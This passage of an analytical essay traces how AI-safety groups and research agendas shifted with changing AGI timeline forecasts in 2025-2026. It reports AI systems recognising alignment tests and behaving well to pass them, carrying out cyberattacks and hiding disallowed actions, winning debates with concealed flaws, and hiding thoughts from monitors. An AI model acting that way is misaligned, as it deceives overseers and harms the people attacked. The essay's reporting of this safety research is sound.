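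The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, responded the next day. Its chief of staff, Oscar Howie, wrote that it would keep a "principles-first" approach, promoting the movement's methods and values without recommending one cause. He expected the centre to fill some of the gaps left by 80,000 Hours, and a week later it published a strategy for looking after the movement. Li, McCurdy and colleagues reported in *CEA is growing again* that 25% more people took part in the centre's programmes in 2025. The movement's main institution was evidently still attracting people after 80,000 Hours narrowed its work, but the total does not show whether fewer of them came out of interest in global health or animal welfare.

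That October, MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) argued that the movement should broaden its role by taking on neglected questions about life after AGI, including the welfare, character and persuasive power of AI systems and how space should be governed. He rejected the ideas that it should fade away as AI safety grew or concentrate on its traditional causes. His position was closer to 80,000 Hours' than to its critics', since he also put AGI at the centre, but he was asking people to explore more problems while 80,000 Hours was dropping some.

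Another critic accused 80,000 Hours of declaring that the search for the best way to do good was over. Koehler replied that people and organisations have always had to pick some intermediate goal. Most charities do, but 80,000 Hours had provided the service of comparing such goals for everyone else.

Probably Good, a smaller careers charity that covers many causes, has taken over the most visible part of that service. Barnes expected it to handle global health, with Animal Advocacy Careers covering animals and 80,000 Hours covering threats to humanity's survival. Several commenters recommended Probably Good to student groups within a day or two of the announcement. In *We grew ~10x last year* (2026), it reported roughly tenfold growth, and it had launched a much improved job board that April. A reader asked how it told apart the results it had caused and those that would have happened anyway,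 which is difficult for every careers charity.

Probably Good was already preparing to grow before 80,000 Hours made its announcement. It had received a large grant from Coefficient Giving to expand in late 2024, a few months earlier. The gap left by 80,000 Hours probably brought it more users. Other general services were much smaller. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers change career, ran all its programmes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. Neither charity is the specialist service for nuclear and biological security that 80,000 Hours had hoped somebody would start.

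## Whether research that needs many years was wrongly given up

Other charities could take over some of 80,000 Hours' advice within months. Research is harder to hand over, because few people understand a specialised theory, and they stop training successors if they move to other work. Stopping such research is a serious mistake if AGI turns out to be far off, or if the research would have helped even with AGI close. The dispute has mostly been about agent foundations research at MIRI, which parted with its researchers in that field in 2024, and the attempt to understand neural networks completely, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up in 2025.

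### Why a deadline counts against theory

Agent foundations researchers hoped to explain goals and agency precisely enough for engineers to know why a safety method works and therefore when it will fail. Tests on existing models can't provide this, because a method that works on them may stop working on smarter ones. But an experiment can improve an existing model within a month, while an unfinished theory of agency may not make any AI safer. Anyone who expects AGI in five years and accepts Soares's illustration, in which the research needs 25 years of sequential work, would seem to have no reason to start.

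Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues left MIRI to continue their work independently. In 2026 the field also gained a possible new home at Resolution, a large alignment theory non-profit that listed agent foundations among its interests.

### The argument that AI could finish the work

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov accepted that people might need decades to make some theories useful, and might not have that long. But he expected AI systems to take over much of alignment research at some point. He argued that people will have to tell those systems what to work on, and can direct them well only towards ideas they already understand fairly well. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory can serve as a prompt. Without one, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which research matters.

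Nesov concluded that people should make as much partial progress as possible in the years or months before AI takes over the research. He thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability of language models and AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned) could more plausibly be useful soon. Someone certain that AGI was three years away could accept his argument, unlike the usual defence of slow research, which is that AGI might come late.

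How much the early work helps depends on what it provides. Suppose a theory needs 25 years of sequential work, the median wait for the decisive kind of AI is three years, and AI systems that can do the research ten times as fast as people arrive in two years. If people work on the theory until those systems arrive, the systems finish it 4.3 years from now, with a 37% chance of being in time. If people wait instead, the systems finish it 4.5 years from now, with a 35% chance. If people do all the work without AI, the chance is 0.3%.

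Two years of human work therefore adds less than two percentage points if it only saves time. It is worth much more if it leads the AI systems to a theory they would otherwise have ignored or misjudged. Nesov's argument depends on this second benefit.

The forum user Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines still made long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory was probably better than nothing, but writing one takes time away from testing existing models or working on governance. If agent foundations is heading in the wrong direction, giving it to AI systems could also entrench its mistakes. He suspected that theorists might favour the argument for continuing this research because it let them carry on as before. That suspicion is reasonable, but MIRI's leaders had the same motive and still gave up most of the work.

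In some fields, a faster researcher can't easily make up for work that wasn't done early. Another reader gave the example of ageing, where AI could analyse decades of measurements only if somebody had started collecting them decades before. Agent foundations doesn't depend on such data, so its early work is valuable only if it produces better concepts.

### Whether AI can do theory before it becomes dangerous

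Nesov's argument depends on AI systems becoming good at theory while people can still use them safely. They improved quickly after he wrote. When Resolution launched in 2026, its founders pointed out that coding agents could now run experiments and frontier models had begun to do original mathematics. For example, AI had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

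Settling an existing conjecture is easier to automate than agent foundations, where researchers often don't know what to try to prove. Resolution's founders wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems did not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. This supports Nesov's case, because if AI is better at proving theorems than at choosing them, human theorists can supply the judgement it lacks. They will matter less once AI also has good judgement, although such a system might be much more dangerous.

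The worry about safety is harder to answer. One of Nesov's readers objected that the AI that people want as a research assistant is itself misaligned. Resolution's founders accepted that AI may become misaligned before it can automate alignment research. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that by the end of 2026, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Companies still got a great deal of useful work from such systems, so occasional bad behaviour doesn't rule out using them for theory, though it does mean that people need to be able to check the results.

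### Whether people can check the results

A computer can check a formal proof. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that this could make theory easier to automate than experiments, because AI is best at tasks whose answers can be clearly checked. He was previously chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Resolution plans to test its theories with experiments too, because it expects its mathematical models of AI to be so simplified that even a formal proof will leave room for doubt. Somebody also has to judge whether the assumptions describe a real AI system, and a capable AI could argue persuasively for bad assumptions.

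Irving gave an example from experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI. Two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. The dishonest debater could win by making a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say that something seemed wrong, but the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving said that nobody had a good solution, and that other methods of using AI to supervise AI could fail in the same way.

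People are better able to check an AI's proofs than its choice of what to prove. This is a reason for human theorists to spend the time they have on concepts and definitions and leave proofs to AI.

### Whether anyone would use the theory in time

The AI systems also have to be available for this research. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, expected AI companies to decide what their AI researchers worked on. Jurkovic thought the companies would probably never assign any of them to a theory their leaders didn't respect, so theorists should put much more effort into credibility. John Wentworth, who thought company leaders would matter little, replied that outsiders could already use nearly the best models for their own research. He expected this to continue as long as at least one leading company kept selling access.

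Others in the discussion doubted that it would. Companies have far more computing power than outsiders, and may keep more of it for themselves once AI can speed up their own research. Thane Ruthenis suggested that they might also withhold models that had become too useful for cyberattacks. If progress accelerated, a 90-day delay could leave outsiders as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. Ruthenis' concern looks justified. In 2026 Resolution expected companies to withhold some of their best models from most users for significant periods, and gave this as one reason for building an organisation large enough to afford good security.

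A finished theory also has to affect what companies build. According to Resolution's founders, no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet influenced how companies train their largest models. Irving thought the methods that work might be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that a company in a race would struggle to adopt them. He wanted AI development to slow down immediately.

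Theory and campaigning compete less than MIRI's decision suggests. A slowdown would give theorists and their AI assistants more time, and it would make it easier for companies to adopt what they find. A group with MIRI's budget may still have to choose between the two, but the field as a whole has a reason to fund both.

### Resolution and the return of money for theory

In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, which launched as Sequent. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power is needed. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving called this its largest AI safety grant ever. The full $160 million is twenty times what MIRI planned to spend in 2026.

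Resolution brought together researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn and generalise. It aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its goal is to find reasons for confidence in an AI system's behaviour that go beyond good test results. One such reason would be a proof that a training method, given enough training time and data, makes unsafe behaviour as rare as people need it to be. Researchers have such proofs for some simple learning systems but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to change that. It plans to prove results under simplified assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

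Its founders wrote that all of their research bets could fail, but that finding out why alignment is hard would still be useful, because clear evidence of an obstacle could help persuade people to slow down.

The grant is strong evidence that money returned to theory, but not that it returned to slow research. Resolution's founders were concerned about having an effect within "the next 2-3 years". They wanted researchers in one building because separate groups exchanging ideas every six months would manage only a few rounds before superintelligence arrived. According to Reed's summary of the interview, Irving's most likely date for superintelligence was two to three years away, but he thought it could take 10 to 20. Resolution plans to use a great deal of AI labour to finish theoretical work quickly, which is close to what Nesov had proposed.

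Short timelines help explain the haste. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation. It approved another $10 million 12 days after the first conversation about it, for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But Resolution's plan depends at least as much on new AI abilities, because it would make little sense if models couldn't do mathematics. Both organisations also expected much more philanthropic money to arrive. If Coefficient Giving had expected AGI in 2050, it might well have funded similar theory, since it considers most of its work worthwhile under long timelines too, but it would have had less reason to decide in six weeks.

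Agent foundations may receive only a small part of the money. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it was one of Resolution's main initial areas, along with philosophy, learning theory and several others. But according to the launch post, Resolution would begin with only some of the areas it listed, depending on which research directors joined. Resolution's founders also hoped to apply ideas from agent foundations to existing language models. This aim is more modest than MIRI's original hope of a general theory of agency.

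Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, though its founders worried that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. The policy is sensible if superintelligence is three years away. But Soares thought a new generation of theorists might have to replace the previous generation's concepts, and if superintelligence is twenty years away, the field will need those theorists and someone other than Resolution will have to train them.

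### If AGI is further off

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made the more familiar argument for slow research, that there may be time for it. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance over the following 45. His median estimate was around 2075. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of those 45 years, a programme that needs 25 years has a 75% to 88% chance of finishing before AGI arrives.

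Benson-Tilsen thought that AGI might still require several major ideas about intelligence, and that each might depend on earlier ones. Developers were rapidly using more computing power, but not adding deep thinkers nearly as fast. He also argued that language models gave a misleading impression of understanding. A person who can talk sensibly about a branch of mathematics can usually recognise its structures in unfamiliar places and change its concepts to fit new problems. He didn't think this was true of language models, which he believed mostly learned concepts already in their data.

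AI progress has seriously weakened this part of his case. He wrote before AI systems began settling open mathematical conjectures, which they can hardly do by repeating sentences from their training data. A median forecast of 2075 is now much harder to defend, though one could still argue that reaching AGI needs a different kind of idea.

His argument about how funders behave holds even if his forecast is wrong. Suppose ten funders agree that 80% of the money should go to projects that pay off within ten years and 20% to slower ones. If each funds only the projects at the top of its own list, all the money goes to the fast projects, which is the wrong split even if every funder's forecast is correct. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect to get funding, and the funders take the lack of proposals as a sign that there is nothing good to fund.

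One dominant funder can avoid this more easily than ten small ones, because it decides how to divide most of the money. Coefficient Giving set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years, and says its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the hedge is large enough, because Resolution's grant could count towards either the short-timeline work or the hedge.

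Benson-Tilsen's view also gives individuals a reason to specialise. He thought nobody would solve alignment if AGI came within five years, so people who could do nothing useful in that time should work on what would help in 20 or 50 years. He suggested, for example, enhancing human intelligence. If alignment is too hard for existing people, he argued, producing enhanced humans a year earlier would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Someone less pessimistic about the next five years has more reason to do work that could help within that time.

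### Google DeepMind stops trying to explain whole networks

Interpretability is a different case because its researchers can work directly on models that companies already use. Its most ambitious version aims to reverse-engineer a neural network completely, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a finished program. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue this aim. In late 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had spent the past year moving to problems whose solutions would more directly help AGI go well.

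The team now judges its methods by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on existing models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. It uses complicated methods only if simple ones fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks before they look for a task to test their findings.

Its main example came from Anthropic's usual alignment tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with noticing a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on just two prompts, without understanding most of what was happening inside the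 model.

Google DeepMind contrasted this with its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second model trained to rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable features, such as a place or a grammatical pattern. The team had hoped the method would eventually make any activity inside a model readable.

The autoencoders became better at reproducing the original activity, but the team didn't know how accurate they had to be to be useful. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

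### How much the change owed to timelines

Google DeepMind's team gave both disappointing results and short timelines as reasons for changing course, but the disappointing results seem to have mattered more. The team wrote that ambitious interpretability had progressed less than it had hoped, both in its own work and in others'. Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version was probably dead because of technical and practical barriers.

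The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, but said it would favour quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thought long-term progress generally came from a series of shorter steps. Timelines did affect which steps it chose. It thought AGI was likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it particularly valued work that would help by then.

The team would therefore probably have given up on sparse autoencoders as its main approach and begun using proxy tasks even if it had expected AGI in 2050, though it might have kept more people on basic science. It didn't ask everyone else to stop, and described complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

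### Gao's defence of complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, soon published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a defence of the older aim. He compared the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which leaves the programmer not knowing when the problem will return. Someone who understands why a model behaves well has a better chance of predicting whether its successor will too, and of telling an honest model from one that is only pretending.

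Gao agreed with Google DeepMind that a field needs regular feedback, but thought ambitious interpretability already had it. Researchers can test an explanation of one part of a model by replacing that part's activity with what the explanation predicts, then checking whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests. Gao took this as a sign that there was plenty of room to measure progress, though a more pessimistic reader could conclude that the methods didn't work.

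His main evidence concerned circuits, the small parts of a network that together produce one behaviour. In 2022 researchers traced how a model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation still left out the network's other main component. Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often fully understand the explanation within a day.

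The comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, because Gao's team trained new models specifically to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an ordinary one. Gao acknowledged this, and he also acknowledged that the method could not scale to frontier models. He hoped it would lead to a fully understood version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, which would show researchers how to approach larger models. He admitted that complete understanding might be impossible.

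One reader thought that it was, because a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. The reader added that if the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it is hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic one. Another reader supported Gao because simpler methods may stop working if developers rely on them too heavily. For example, a company that trains a model until its monitor no longer detects bad thoughts may produce a model that hides them. The same reader thought a project was promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort "plus maybe lots of AI labour". Nesov made the same argument, which suits interpretability better than agent foundations in one respect, because researchers can check an explanation by running the model.

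### What researchers found in 2026

Google DeepMind had good reasons to be disappointed with sparse autoencoders, but later results suggest that researchers may not need them to make sense of a network. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because many neurons, the small units in a network that become more or less active depending on their input, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that researchers needed no more neurons than autoencoder features to account for what a model was doing.

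That October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped develop methods at OpenAI for studying neurons and had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He returned to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model whose last layer contained almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. He applied later design improvements to the model without changing its size or training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

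Cammarata also re-examined a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Researchers had used it as evidence that networks put unrelated ideas in the same neuron when they lack room to separate them. He found that it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimated that about 90% of neurons in language models had one main function.

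The same news report quotes prominent critics of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought that more than 99.99% of what happens inside leading models was still unexplained. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what each part does without knowing what billions of parts do together.

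In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were sparse, and that short descriptions could capture what they did and help predict when they would be active. In one test on a language model with 35 billion parameters, the researchers kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the network chosen for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

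That test used a single model. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token because it has so many more. As a model grows, its parts may remain readable while a full explanation of any one answer becomes much longer.

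Earlier studies had mostly focused on what makes a neuron active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examined what a neuron adds to the model's output. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

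One neuron, for instance, added the name "John" both when the model was asked about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it was asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, so the neuron's role is clear from its effect on the output but not from what activates it. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related ideas.

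*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports tests of neurons in practical safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that need training, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped to show that most of the methods tested for making models forget dangerous knowledge had only hidden it.

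These results partly support Gao. They make it less likely that the failures of sparse autoencoders reflected a basic limit on how well people can understand networks, and the neuron research has already passed some of the practical tests that Google DeepMind asked for. The results don't show that anyone can completely reverse-engineer a frontier model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on companies' own models, whose designs are secret.

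Anthropic's interpretability team was also moving towards Google DeepMind's approach. On 3 December 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap published, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had shifted from a long-term attempt to understand networks fully to work that would affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models had become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning had become a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. The team also had to investigate what models had been "thinking" when they attacked other people's systems. Anthropic would have needed to investigate this even if it had expected superintelligence in 2050, because the misbehaving models were already in use. The team kept some basic research on how models think and generalise, while Goodfire continued to study the neurons themselves.

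## When forecasts moved later: late 2025 and early 2026

In the second half of 2025, many forecasters decided that AGI was further away than they had thought. By then MIRI, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot had all changed course, at least partly because they expected rapid progress. If that expectation was behind the changes, longer forecasts might have led the groups to undo some of them. None of the three reversed course, but the longer forecasts lasted only a few months, which weakens this as a test of why the groups changed.

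Nikola Jurkovic, who had worked on forecasting methods with Lifland, revised his forecasts twice in two years. In December 2024 he published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a planning guide that drew on workshops with about 50 participants. His median date for AGI, which he defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, was the end of 2027. In February 2026 he added a note moving it to the end of 2029. He wrote that his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and that AI had affected research and everyday work less than he expected. In November 2026, his *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* put the median for superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI, at perhaps early 2028.

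The table compares his change with three others. The figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Where a forecaster gave only a year, the wait is measured to the middle of that year.

| Forecaster | Earlier median | Median in early 2026 | Wait at the earlier date | Wait in early 2026 |
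|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 (April 2025) | December 2030 | 3.2 years | 4.9 years |
| Lifland | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 | 6.2 years | 9.0 years |
| Jurkovic | End of 2027 (December 2024) | End of 2029 | 3.0 years | 3.9 years |
| Metaculus | July 2031 (start of 2025) | November 2033 | 6.5 years | 7.8 years |

The forecast dates moved later by two to three and a half years, but the time remaining, which matters more for planning, grew by less because about a year had passed. Jurkovic's AGI date moved two years later, but anyone following his forecast had only about eleven months more than when he wrote the guide.

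### Why the dates slipped

Much of the disappointment concerned reasoning models such as o3. People in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also make them better at messier work. Wiblin (2026) says in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that it mostly didn't. The models became much better at mathematics but still couldn't organise an event on their own.

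Wiblin gave two further reasons to expect slower gains. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to have come from letting them think for longer, and the world didn't have enough chips to keep multiplying that time. Their training was also inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computing power a millionth as efficiently as teaching a model to predict the next word.

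The AI Futures Project's first model had not allowed for AI research getting harder as researchers use up the easiest improvements. Correcting this moved the project's forecasts one to two years later, Wiblin reported.

AI was still progressing faster than usual, but more slowly than the most aggressive forecasts had predicted. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human professional. Ryan Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that this length had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. But he had seen fairly good arguments that models might be managing eight-hour tasks by then, and they weren't. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concluded that forecasters as a whole had little reason to lower their expectations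 much.

Expectations began shifting back toward shorter timelines before Wiblin's episode was released. In December 2025, programmers began reporting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects on its own. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved its AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, reversing more than half of Kokotajlo's previous shift to later dates. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July, Wiblin wondered whether the first episode was the "worst-timed thing" he had ever published. He also now thought that longer thinking time had contributed less than people had believed. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated progress. He included himself, even though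 he had written 80,000 Hours' case for AGI by 2030.

### Whether anyone turned back

MIRI went further in its new direction while forecasts moved later. It published its book in September 2025 and its draft treaty in November, and in December it budgeted more for outreach than for research. BlueDot opened its incubator that autumn and called for 100,000 people to be working on AI safety by 2030. A year later, it was still offering its strategy course in a five-day format.

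In 2026, 80,000 Hours made the forecast date in its announcement less specific, but it kept its strategy and continued hiring for its work on AI.

Coefficient Giving is a poorer test of whether groups changed course when forecasts moved later. It says most of its AI teams hedge across different timelines, so it had less to reverse. In 2026 it approved its largest AI safety grant ever.

One possible explanation is that the change in forecasts was too small to alter groups' plans, although it did strengthen the case for slow research. Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years, but he thought there was a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Suppose, as before, that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. A ten-year research programme then has an 11% chance of finishing before AGI arrives if the median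 wait is 3.2 years, as in Kokotajlo's first forecast, and a 24% chance if it is 4.9 years, as in his second. The research would have to be about 7.8 times as valuable as a six-month campaign to deserve the same effort under the first forecast, and 3.8 times as valuable under the second. A group that had only narrowly preferred the campaign should have reconsidered.

In autumn 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years, which put AGI in about 2032. Kokotajlo's forecast was earlier than that even after he lengthened it. MIRI had changed course despite this later forecast, mostly because it thought alignment was too hard.

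The other groups also had reasons that didn't depend on AGI arriving in the 2020s. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016. BlueDot had redesigned its courses partly because it wasn't sure what people needed to learn. Jurkovic likewise wrote, after moving his median to the end of 2029, that his recommendations still stood. This is reasonable, since he had been arguing against plans made for a wait of 10 or 20 years. A four-year wait would hardly change his main suggestions, which were to skip preparatory steps where possible, to join the few organisations with influence over the outcome, and to concentrate on what had to happen before AGI.

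Wiblin made the point more generally, using an argument from the policy researcher Helen Toner. Well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who once thought human-level AI was decades away, now thought it was probably about ten years away. Wiblin did not think ten years would be a comfortable amount of time to prepare either.

Reversing course would also have been difficult, because MIRI's theorists had left and 80,000 Hours had built a video team around its new subject. A group that began undoing such changes in January 2026 would have seen forecasts move earlier again by April, before it had got very far. MIRI had needed more than two years to produce its book, so eight months of later forecasts were unlikely to lead to a visible reversal.

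The groups may also have kept their new plans because they were attached to them. They had treated shorter forecasts as a reason to change, but when forecasts lengthened they concluded that the same plans suited later dates too. 80,000 Hours had never named a condition for reversing its plan, although a forum user had asked for one. This behaviour is consistent with rationalising, but also with having a plan that was sound under both shorter and longer forecasts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team provides some evidence that attachment was not the main explanation. When it announced its own change of direction in late 2025, it had no earlier public pivot to defend, yet it still cited the chance of AGI within two to five years.

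The groups' other reasons for changing course and the shortness of the period seem enough to explain why none of them reversed course. Any attachment to their new plans would be easier to detect after several years of slow progress, and there has been no such stretch yet.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

On 18 March 2026, between the two swings in opinion, Toby Ord published *Broad timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that most people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide whether timelines are short or long. His reasons were that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that most of them are very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after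 that and 24% later. On that forecast, a plan built only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's own median forecast was 2038, and his 80% range ran from 3 years to 100. He did not think this uncertainty excused delay, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as though it won't. He wanted governments and universities to do much more to prepare for AI arriving early. But he thought that people working on AI risk were already preparing heavily for this, and might have gone beyond guarding against an early date to relying on one. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had made a similar complaint in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, writing that the field overemphasised plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

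An organisation that took Ord's advice would still do some urgent work, but it would also keep some projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, building a movement or training students. Ord guessed that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would remain their best about half the time after they accounted for the chance that AI would arrive first.

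It would also rely less on present conditions. By 2035 different companies might lead, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have made voters much more supportive of regulation. Ord therefore advised against tailoring plans closely to today's politics or compromising one's values to please whoever is in power now. He also warned against public statements that would discredit the field if AI came late. MIRI called for a halt that few politicians supported at the time and declined to soften its message. Those choices fit some of Ord's advice surprisingly well, though parting with its theorists fits much less well.

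Readers raised several objections to the essay. One reader agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early dates. This reader gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and argued that if it came that soon, fewer people would be working on the problem, the danger would be greater, and it would be easier to see what to do because less would have changed. The reader added that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early.

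That last claim matters most for organisations, and it holds better for some work than others. A method for monitoring AI agents may still be useful in 2035, but a campaign built around this year's Congress probably won't be, and a doctorate abandoned in 2025 won't help anyone then.

Another reader doubted that the field was well prepared for AI to arrive early, even though many people talked about short timelines. The reader argued that too many people were trying to solve alignment and too few were trying to gain more time, and that researchers studying the other problems AI might cause hardly ever asked how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

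A third complained that a wide range is hard to explain to friends, who find "between 2030 and 2040" unhelpfully vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out its happening before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Unlike a forecast of 2030 alone, that statement would not be wrong if 2030 passed uneventfully. Broad forecasts can also change less over time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July after many others had moved their dates earlier again, Ord still thought transformative AI was probably about a decade away.

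### A proposal to reconsider in 2028

In June 2025, before most of the forecasts lengthened, *Consider chilling out in 2028* was published by Valentine, who had belonged to the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong since 2011. He proposed that people pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today". He compared setting a date in advance to placing a stop-loss order, which sells a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level.

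Valentine suspected that the sense that catastrophe was approaching came partly from emotional distress, and that distressed people would keep finding reasons for alarm whatever happened. He also thought the community had spent two decades frightening people into giving money or joining in, with unclear results and a lot of burnout. He didn't ask anyone to stop immediately, and he had ordered a copy of MIRI's book himself.

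The strongest reply was that he had chosen the wrong year. One reader wrote that most people with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037, and did not expect anything terrible to have happened by 2028. A quiet 2028 would therefore be very weak evidence against their view. This is true even of Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which gave only a 27% chance of AGI by 2028. If someone thought that forecast and one with no chance of AGI before 2040 were equally likely to be right, a quiet 2028 would raise their probability for the later forecast from 50% to only 58%.

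Another reader thought that relaxing in 2028 was "exactly the wrong policy", because people should rest while AGI is far off and work hardest as it gets close. Others pointed out that a delay is hardly any evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be.

Valentine admitted that he hadn't known how many people expected AGI in the 2030s, and another commenter later acknowledged that he no longer favoured the policy. He still wanted to know what anyone could observe by 2028 that would show that distress, rather than evidence, was driving the alarm. Commenters mostly described what would change their forecast dates instead. One suggested that 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to reconsider. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the present rate much beyond 2030, so if transformative AI has not arrived by those dates, there will be a specific reason to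 expect slower progress afterward.

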